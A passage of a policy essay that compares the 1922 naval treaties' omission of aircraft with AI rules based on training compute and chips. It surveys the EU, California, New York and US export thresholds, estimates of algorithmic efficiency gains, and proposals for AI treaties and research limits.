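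Years of limits might also have left Japan with fewer trained airmen. A factory could build a bomber much faster than a navy could train an experienced crew. Japan was already short of crews in 1941. Tsukamoto cites Peattie's estimate that it had about 3,500 naval pilots, compared with more than 6,000 in the US Navy and Marine Corps. Japan had to take instructors from training units for the attack on Pearl Harbor. The shortage would probably have been worse if the navy had had fewer aircraft to fly before 1937, unless it had trained its men on civil aircraft, as Germany did.

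A treaty might have helped the Allies most by requiring governments to exchange information. American officers could visit Japanese air stations and factories until the early 1930s, according to Balloons to Drones' *Blinded by the Rising Sun*. After war began in China, they had to rely on press releases and chance sightings, and they increasingly underrated Japanese airmen. If Phillips had known that torpedo bombers with a radius of 650 miles could reach him, he might not have gone to Kuantan without fighters. But the information would have had to stay accurate after Japan left the treaties. According to the Admiralty's history, the British counted twelve Japanese heavy cruisers in 1941 when there were eighteen, because Japan had secretly given six other cruisers bigger guns.

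Japan would also have had to agree to a limit on aircraft. In 1930 its naval officers accepted fewer cruisers than they wanted and asked for aircraft in return. If the London treaty had limited aircraft in the same ratio, the government would have had nothing comparable to offer them, and might have refused to sign. The limits on ships could then have ended several years earlier. Equal numbers of aircraft, as in the 1933 draft, would have been easier for Japan to accept, but the United States would have had to give up the advantage that its industry and money gave it.

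## Limits on AI hardware and the pace of software, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the United States began restricting China's access to the chips that companies use to train advanced AI models. The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws that apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. All these rules depend on hardware, which officials can measure about as easily as a ship's tonnage. Meanwhile, developers have learned to get the same results with much less hardware, though researchers disagree about how much less.

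### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A language model consists of numbers called parameters, which the developer adjusts by having the model predict text, one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. Each token takes about two operations per parameter for the prediction and four more for the adjustment, so

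training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For example, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, and it rises as methods, data and software improve. Researchers calculate effective compute by multiplying physical compute by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. If developers now need only a third of the compute they once needed for the same result, 10^25 FLOP today is equivalent to 3 × 10^25 FLOP at the old efficiency.

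The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, while efficiency grows two- to sixfold. Together, these figures imply that effective compute grows ten- to thirtyfold a year.

### Why regulators chose hardware

Sastry and colleagues set out the case for regulating hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Training a leading model is hard to hide because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Governments can measure computing power and check what companies report. They can also deny someone chips, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm or a trained model can copy it again.

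The fourth reason is that very few firms can make the chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. A government with influence over any of these firms can affect chip supply everywhere.

These are good reasons to think governments can regulate compute, but they do not show how closely compute matches what a model can do, which also depends on software.

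### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so falls under these rules, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to the market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million.

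The threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses a systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model does not, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

California's law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* noted that New York was still considering a bill when California passed its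 law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The act also has a threshold of 10^26 operations and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The American chip controls instead require exporters to get a licence to send the best AI chips to certain countries, above all China. Chinese companies could get round this by renting chips in other countries and using them over the internet. On 15 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export control agency, announced a rule to stop this (BIS, 2026). It took effect four days later.

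Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 16,000. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s.

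If those 750 chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which developers commonly use in training, they would take about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations. A Chinese company could therefore stay within the limit and still train a model that reaches the EU's threshold, but only slowly. It could not get around the limit by dividing the work among several buildings, because the rule counts data centres that share computing resources together.

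The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to American-owned customers. Officials feared that chips sent to these countries would end up in China. At the same time, the agency formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it had not enforced since May 2025. That rule would have introduced a worldwide licensing system and controls on some trained models.

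| Rule | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP of training | Triggers duties |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations of training | Triggers duties |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations of training | Triggers duties from 2027 |
| US chip export controls | Performance of each chip | Deny hardware to a rival |
| US remote-access rule, 19 November 2026 | 12 million units of processing performance | Denies a rival the use of hardware abroad |

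None of these rules limits how many chips an American or European company may own or how much compute it may use to train a model. The export controls come closest, but they apply to other countries' companies.

#### Should the EU raise or lower its threshold?

Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to keep it up to date, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments wanted an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold dated from 2023, and tens of models were likely to exceed it within months. It was still 10^25 in the official text of 27 July.

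Whether the threshold should be raised or lowered depends on its purpose. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as a way to identify models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, which is a reason to raise it as companies train larger models. But if the aim is to cover every model as capable as the best ones of 2023, the Commission should lower it, because developers can now build such models with less compute.

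According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), California's legislators wrote into the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

### How researchers measure efficiency

The simplest way to measure software progress is to choose a level of performance and find the models that reached it with the least compute at different dates. The slope of a line through these points gives the rate of improvement. But researchers seldom have many points, because companies often keep their training compute secret and models soon reach the top scores on most tests. One such comparison gave an improvement of 30,000 times a year, a figure researchers don't take seriously.

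A more elaborate method is to fit a statistical model relating performance to compute and time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, using 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so even if their assumptions hold, the true rate could have been much faster or slower.

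Anson Ho, the study's lead author, and his co-authors also assumed that every developer had equally good software at any given time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Ho accepted the researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism that this assumption could badly distort the result, and that the true rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

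#### Do the gains depend on scale?

A bigger objection is that a better method may not save the same proportion of compute for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with old and new methods. They compared LSTMs, the networks commonly used for language before 2017, with transformers, the design behind today's language models.

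For both designs, the avoidable part of the prediction error falls as a power of compute:

transformer error = a × C^(−α)

LSTM error = b × K^(−β)

Here C and K are the amounts of compute, and the other letters are constants found by experiment. When the two errors are equal, the LSTM needs K ÷ C times as much compute as the transformer. This ratio is proportional to C^(α/β − 1), so the transformer's advantage grows with scale if α is larger than β. For example, if α is 30 per cent larger, the advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

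The experiments fitted this pattern. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Most of the other improvements tested saved less than half the compute, and the saving did not grow with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which was on the trend for notable models in 2023 but less than the very largest used. They estimated a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012, or about 2.1 times a year. The change from LSTMs to transformers accounted for a factor of 352. Developers gained another factor of 3.7 by better balancing model size and the amount of training text. At very small scales, around 10^16 FLOP, the total gain was perhaps only 20 times, which is less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

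On this view, a developer who cannot get more chips also misses much of the benefit of better software. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including those set by regulation, might slow algorithmic progress substantially. Limits on hardware would then be more effective than estimates of fast algorithmic progress suggest.

However, their largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, and they extended the results to models about 100,000 times larger, so a small error in either exponent would make a big difference. Ho and colleagues had also looked for changes in the exponents and found them negligible. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found no statistically significant change in the returns to compute between successive periods from late 2022. This is weaker evidence against Gundlach's result than it might seem, because developers had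 already switched to transformers by then, and researchers had published the better balance of text and model size earlier in 2022.

There is also a question about cause and effect. Cunningham and colleagues, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), accept that past improvements mostly helped large models. They illustrate this with an extreme case in which

capability = min(A, T) × T

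where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it further achieves nothing until the developer gets more compute. They add, though, that researchers may have found methods suited to large scales because companies kept buying more chips. If governments had stopped them from doing so, the researchers might have looked harder for methods that work on small machines.

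#### The estimates of 2026

Two experiments published in 2026 suggest slow progress at small scales. Patel and Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models on combinations of published methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP per model, and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. Together, they improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. Multiplying the two factors would give about 44, so combining the gains from individual improvements in this way can exaggerate progress.

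In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach used a public contest in which entrants train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. Every entrant uses the same text, and the organisers record each winning method. He estimated an improvement of about 1.6 times a year. Allowing for better data raised the estimate to around 2.2 times, though he had to infer the effect of data from incomplete information about a 2019 model.

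Researchers who study finished commercial models get higher figures. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits trend lines to the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and gives 16 to 60 times a year, depending on how one averages the lines. This measures how quickly later developers can match an existing model, and it includes improvements made after the main stage of training. Ho's best guess, which also includes those improvements, is about 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

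*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price customers pay for a model to reach a given test score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. It attributed a factor of about three a year to better algorithms, after adjusting for cheaper hardware and focusing on models that anyone can download, to reduce the effect of changing profit margins. This estimate covers the cost of running models, which can fall for different reasons from the cost of training them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled it with three estimates from training and got a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5.

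Much of the disagreement arises because researchers count different things. The small experiments leave out reasoning training and any gains that appear only at large scales. Comparisons of finished models include both, but also copying from larger models and training aimed at particular tests. These broader figures are less reliable, but they are more relevant to a compute threshold, because a model's capability matters to the public however its developer achieved it.

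### What happens to a fixed threshold

Suppose that a model took 10^25 FLOP to train and that the compute needed to match it halves every eight months. There are three halvings in two years, so a developer would then need

10^25 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP

An equally capable model would be well below the EU's threshold, so the law would not presume that it posed a systemic risk. Under Ho's newer estimate of 10 times a year, the developer would need only 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold.

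| Estimate | Improvement per year | FLOP needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 times | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, with halving every eight months | 2.8 times | 1.25 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 10^23 |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 3.9 × 10^22 to 2.8 × 10^21 |

The further a model's training compute is above the EU's threshold, the longer it takes before an equally capable model can be trained with compute below it. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, this would take one year at Ho's newer rate, 27 months if the compute required halves every eight months, or five years at Patel and Han's rate.

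These calculations assume that past rates continue at a fixed scale. Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to doubt this, since a developer can switch from LSTMs to transformers only once. They imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same further improvement, in which only part of the network processes each token. Their efficiency appears to rise by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. A model from 2023 already had the transformer's advantages, so they cannot reduce the compute needed to match it.

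Even so, the trend toward more efficient training is a problem for rules based on compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that governments would have to keep lowering any threshold meant to catch dangerous models, and that developers could eventually train such models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. In the extreme case, a single consumer graphics card would be enough. A fast gaming card running all year might perform about 2 × 10^21 operations. If a dangerous model took 10^26 FLOP today, efficiency would have to improve 50,000-fold before that card could train it in a year. That would take almost ten years if efficiency tripled annually, but less than three if it rose sixtyfold annually. The faster rate is unlikely to continue over such a wide range if small machines benefit less from new methods.

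### What training compute leaves out

A developer can save compute by distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a larger one. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with only 3 per cent of its training compute. The same saving on a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would put the smaller one at 3 × 10^24, below all the thresholds. Distillation mainly helps a developer catch up, since somebody must first train the larger model.

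European officials have partly dealt with this. According to Technology's Legal Edge, they include the compute used for the original model when they decide whether a distilled model counts as general-purpose. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* adds that developers must count the compute they use to generate artificial training data. These rules are easiest to apply when one company owns both models. A company that trains on answers from a competitor's model usually does not know how much compute the competitor used.

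Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it do more computation before it answers. Reasoning models work through a problem in many steps and may try several approaches. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this improved early reasoning models as much as using roughly ten times the compute in the main training stage. On the tests behind that estimate, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like an older one trained with 2 × 10^25. The thresholds include the extra training that teaches a model to reason, but not the operations it performs for each user.

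Chip controls affect the running of AI models as well as their training, because both require chips. The remote-access rule of November 2026 counts the computing power a data centre provides, not the operations used in training, so it can also restrict the running of models. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which suggest things such as products or videos. A company with few chips might train an efficient model below every threshold and still be unable to offer long, careful answers to millions of people.

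### Does hardware still hold developers back?

AI companies behave as if better software cannot easily replace chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of this pays for serving customers, so not all of it shows a need for larger training runs. But Anthropic would have little reason to increase its spending about fourfold each year if software improvements were an easy substitute.

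Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend of the company's earlier models, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment, Decrypt reported in October 2026 in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company saw no significant acceleration in its overall progress, although AI was by then writing most of its production code. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave software more credit in an interview published on 29 November, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two statements are compatible, but they make it harder to say how much of the improvement came from chips.

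The Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it can no longer use Nvidia chips abroad, according to unnamed sources in a November 2026 Business Times report, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The rule is too new to test this forecast. If the forecast is right, losing the chips would delay Moonshot considerably but not stop it.

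Some evidence, however, suggests that AI software can improve without much more hardware. Ho observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. Tadepalli considers whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up progress with no additional chips or human staff. In his model, they could do so only if AI takes over research tasks quickly enough and each doubling of research effort at least doubles the work AI can do with the same chips. He estimates that efficiency grows by 0.92 a year and research staff by 0.86, both in natural logarithms. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.07, barely above the 1 required for acceleration.

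Because the margin is so narrow, the result depends heavily on uncertain estimates of efficiency. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of Ho's simulations, but he does not treat that figure as the probability of such an acceleration. His model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. Many methods that work in small trials fail in large ones, so even a very able AI researcher might have to wait for chips to test its ideas. Ho thinks such bottlenecks make runaway progress less likely, though not impossible.

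### Who benefits from better software?

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, distinguishes two effects of more efficient training. The access effect is that more developers can afford to train a model of a given capability. The performance effect is that developers who could already afford such a model can use the new methods to train a better one, which lets the companies with the most compute stay ahead.

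Suppose one company can use 10^27 FLOP and another 10^25. If efficiency improves tenfold, their effective compute rises to 10^28 and 10^26. The smaller company can now build models it could not build before, but the larger one still has a hundred times as much effective compute. If the gains are greater at large scales, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the gap widens.

Secrecy can also widen the gap between AI developers. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) examines how developers with modest resources catch up with the leaders, and its basic model assumes that everyone benefits from new methods. It acknowledges that a leading company might keep its data and algorithms to itself, which would slow the others down. According to the paper, they would still catch up in the long run as long as some improvements reached the whole field.

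Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the companies with the most compute will usually discover dangerous capabilities first, and that governments should use the time before others acquire them to prepare defences. A threshold can help even if it misses later copies, because it covers the first developers to train on a very large scale. How long governments have depends on how fast software improves. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute could match the leader's present model in two years. At Tadepalli's estimate of 2.5 times a year, it would need about five.

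## Does AI governance repeat the choice of 1922?

Writers on AI policy have cited the Washington treaty both for and against an international agreement on AI. They say little about its omission of aircraft, although this is the closest parallel to rules that count chips and training operations but not software.

### What other writers take from the treaty

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how governments might eventually relax a cap on training compute. Finke regards the 1922 treaty as a relative success, and finds it relevant because it put numerical limits on ships that nobody had yet designed. Finke accepts that better algorithms and training data would keep improving AI under a compute cap, but does not connect this with naval aircraft.

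The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI's Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), sets out a draft treaty for the United States and China to lead. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists the Washington treaty among the precedents. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a version of the draft's article on training, *Article IV*, which cites by name the 1922 table of ships to be scrapped. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a speaker presenting the proposal says such precedents show that countries have done similar things before, not that a treaty on AI would be easy.

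The R Street Institute, an American think tank, draws the opposite lesson in *AI Dialogue with China*, arguing that Japan gained by leaving the naval treaties because its rivals had planned their fleets around the limits. The naval record only weakly supports this. Japan gave notice in 1934, but the limits applied until the end of 1936, and Congress's reluctance to pay held back American carriers for longer than the treaty did.

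The R Street Institute also says that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, since a model's parameter count is a poor guide to its capability. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* similarly contrasts AI with earlier arms races, in which counting battleships or missiles showed who was ahead. But tonnage was a worse measure than these comparisons suggest. Around 1930 Britain had nearly 50% more carrier tonnage than the United States, yet its carriers had room for fewer aircraft. Officials can count training compute, as they could tonnage, but both leave out much of what determines strength.

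### The argument in steps

The case that AI rules repeat the choice of 1922 runs as follows:

1. A rule limits or counts something large and visible, such as carriers or training compute.
2. Something the rule leaves out, such as aircraft or software, multiplies what the visible thing can do.
3. The part left out improves faster than governments revise the rule.
4. The rule therefore loses its force.

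Whether the conclusion follows depends on the rule's purpose. The delegates in Washington mainly wanted to save money and fix the relative strength of the navies. If every navy's aircraft had become twice as effective, the ratio of five to three would have stayed the same. The ratio became misleading only when one navy used its ships better than another, as the Americans did when Reeves crowded aircraft onto their decks.

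A rule meant to keep a danger below some absolute level is more vulnerable, because it becomes less effective even if everyone improves equally. The EU's threshold is such a rule, at least if it is meant to identify models that could do serious harm. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than half the EU's threshold, yet they describe the model as near the frontier at the time they wrote.

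American chip controls are mainly meant to keep American AI ahead of Chinese AI. Software progress alone doesn't necessarily narrow that lead, because American companies can use better software too. The lead would narrow if Chinese developers improved their methods faster, or if they could copy American methods while keeping their own methods secret.

### Carrier aircraft or land-based bombers?

Better carrier aircraft made each ship more valuable, but they still needed the ship. Land-based bombers gave Japan more striking power at sea without using any carrier tonnage. A simple formula separates the two effects:

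total capability = a × H + L

Here H is the amount of hardware that a rule covers, a is the gain from better aircraft or software, and L is the capability available without that hardware. If a doubles, the first term can be twice as large under the same cap on H, but halving H still halves that term. Cutting H does not change L.

The most capable AI models still depend mostly on hardware that can be counted, because developers need thousands of specialised chips to train them. If new methods save more computing power at large scales, as some efficiency experiments suggest, better software makes that hardware more valuable.

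Small models belong to the second. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes a growing shift towards running distilled models on local or privately controlled machines. Fine-tuning an existing model also takes little compute, typically less than 1 per cent of the amount used in the main stage of training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that is less than 10^23 FLOP.

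These models still need chips, just as land-based bombers needed airfields, so a rule's effect on them depends on whether it covers the chips they use. MIRI's draft would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 16 H100s would perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year and would need five years to reach the draft's absolute limit on training, 10^24 FLOP. But if the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, then after about 18 months a one-year run on this unmonitored cluster could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 FLOP today.

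Developers might also divide a large training run among many small clusters. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* points out that this suits reinforcement learning, because the machines exchange fewer updates. The 1922 treaty left a similar gap by not limiting small carriers.

Land-based bombers could not replace carriers everywhere. Japan's G4M bomber, for example, could not fly from the Marshall Islands to Pearl Harbor and back. Similarly, an AI model trained on a few chips cannot match the best models. However, the amount of hardware needed for any particular capability keeps falling. Better software therefore first makes large groups of chips more capable, as better aircraft did for carriers. Later it lets developers reach the same capability with only a few chips, much as land-based bombers let navies attack ships without using carriers.

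Cyberattack is a practical example. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and it gave selected defenders access first. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), who recount this in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think the early access only delayed the spread of the capability. Even a delay, though, gives defenders time to repair their systems.

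Letting a model compute for longer before it answers is closer to the carrier case, because each use then takes more chips. But Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, doubts that a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, could make good use of 100,000 times as much computation. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing threshold regimes and found none that imposed a duty based on inference, the computation used to run a finished model. The 1922 treaty likewise left aircraft aboard cruisers out of its count of carriers.

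### Where the comparison breaks down

A navy that had used up its carrier tonnage could not add another carrier without scrapping an old one, whereas a company that passes the EU's threshold can keep training if it meets the extra duties. An outdated threshold therefore causes different problems from an outdated cap. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave median estimates of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. These estimates suggest that a fixed threshold could overload regulators with large models while missing smaller ones that are just as capable.

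Caps that would prohibit training above a set amount of compute exist only in proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give a figure for the cap. One sets it at 10^24 FLOP, another at 10^25, and two at 10^27. If software progress triples efficiency each year, it would take more than six years to make up the thousandfold difference between the lowest and highest. The delegates in 1921 could start from existing fleets, but nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge in explaining why they chose a low limit.

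The American chip controls also differ from the Washington treaty because China never agreed to them. They more closely resemble the Allied restrictions on German aviation. Dodge and Hochberg argue that treaties which count and cap weapons cannot work for a general-purpose technology, and that China would cheat. They recommend that the United States instead deny China chips, manufacturing tools, software and skilled people.

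They cite estimates that these advantages might last five to ten years, but their own examples show how people can evade the controls. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations trying to use restricted American chips through cloud services. German aircraft firms had similarly got round the Allied rules by building abroad. But the Allies could send inspectors into German factories, a right the United States does not have in China.

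The two countries have agreed on something much narrower. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Like the Hague rules for air warfare, this agreement covers how armed forces use a technology. It does not limit how many chips either country can have or how good its software can become.

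A released AI model is also easier to copy than an aircraft. Within days or weeks of DeepSeek-R1's release, companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Huawei had built it into their own services, according to Dodge and Hochberg. A navy that obtained the plans of a new bomber still had to build a factory, make the aircraft and train crews. Reeves's methods were more like software, since another navy could have adopted them without building new ships. But secrecy and caution delayed the British navy's adoption of them by more than a decade.

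Governments can revise some AI rules much faster than the five naval powers could amend their treaty. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, though it had not done so by July 2026. In MIRI's draft treaty, a technical body would update the limits, subject to an American or Chinese veto. In an emergency, its director-general could change them for up to thirty days without American or Chinese approval. The countries would also review the whole treaty every three years, whereas the Washington treaty provided for a review only after eight years.

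### Controls on the software itself

Governments and researchers have proposed controls on AI models and methods as well as hardware. These proposals face the same objections as a limit on aircraft did in 1921: the technology has civil uses, and inspection is difficult.

#### Model weights

A model's weights are its parameters after training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of some of the largest models, but not weights that anyone could download. In May the Commerce Department withdrew the rule, two days before it was due to take effect, saying it would have stifled American innovation.

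This was a version of the civil-use objection, since American companies wanted to sell the same models to businesses abroad. But most of the rule concerned chips, so its withdrawal does not show that a control on weights alone would have failed. Only a few companies owned models that large, and the government could have supervised those companies without inspecting anyone in China. It would have had more trouble detecting a theft, because a thief can send a file across a border without shipping anything.

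Although the rule controlled model weights, it still used a training threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which ones, so it would have missed an equally capable model that took less compute to train.

#### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that developers have already published is exempt, and open-source exports would need only a simplified licence.

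The exemptions deal with much of the civil-use objection, since foreign customers could keep using Chinese services. But they also leave open the easiest ways for capability to spread. A foreign company could train its own model on a Chinese model's answers, or download a Chinese model that is already public.

Inspection is less of a problem than it was for the Washington delegates because the Chinese government would be checking its own companies. Officials can see a large company open a service abroad more easily than they can detect an engineer sending a file. But the draft would limit who else could have the technology without slowing software progress inside China, somewhat as if a naval power had stopped selling aircraft but kept improving its own.

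#### Limits on research

MIRI's draft goes much further, pairing the cap on training with an article that restricts research likely to bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. The restricted research includes work on training methods that greatly reduce the compute a general-purpose model needs, methods for training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which research countries had to monitor and which they had to ban.

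Scher and colleagues give three reasons for limiting research as well as chips. First, steady gains in efficiency would eventually force governments to monitor home computers. Second, a single discovery could save several years' worth of compute. They cite an estimate that the transformer design reduced the compute required by a factor of 7.2. Third, somebody might find a way to build advanced AI with far fewer chips than the present approach needs.

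The civil-use objection is stronger here than it was for carrier aircraft. Airlines had no use for a torpedo bomber with folding wings, but a better way to train a general-purpose model is useful to almost every AI company. The draft permits work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. Officials would still have to decide whether a method developed for a medical model would also improve a general one.

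But MIRI does not share one assumption behind the convertibility argument of 1921, that governments should not hold back civil development. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence could cause human extinction and are willing to give up some benefits of AI to prevent it. Someone who thinks the danger is small could reject their proposal for the same reason the delegates left airlines alone.

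Inspectors from the United States and China could check compliance by interviewing researchers, monitoring where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. They would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because relatively few people do the most important work. They added up the contributors named by six leading AI projects, which came to 2,708, and estimated that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only a few hundred are essential.

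The plan is weakest against small projects. Scher and colleagues admit that a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. In 2025, they also thought existing AI systems were probably not capable enough to do much to bring superintelligence closer. By November 2026, AI was helping Google DeepMind build new models. If AI systems do more of the research, interviews with people will reveal less of it. Inspectors would then have to look at what the chips were running, which Scher and colleagues say would be more intrusive.

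Inspection also exposes secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. They could not agree, and the treaty they signed left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify from a distance. For similar reasons, a treaty on AI could easily limit large data centres but not research.

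Daley considers a more modest agreement requiring the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Each would get a warning without having to accept a cap. The naval treaty similarly required governments to tell one another when they laid down a ship. But a rival could also use the records that verify a training run to learn what a company is working on, and better AI would help the rival learn more from them.

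### Compute as a first filter

A compute threshold does not have to measure danger accurately if it is used only to decide which models to examine more closely. Heim and Koessler (2024) defend thresholds on these grounds in *Training Compute Thresholds* and treat capability tests as a supplement. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, when there is no model to test yet. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in such models first.

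A threshold used this way can include some harmless models, because testing them is merely unnecessary. Missing a dangerous model is more serious. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore argues that regulators should use compute to choose models for scrutiny, but should base important decisions, such as whether a risky activity goes ahead, on the models' capabilities and likely harm rather than on compute.

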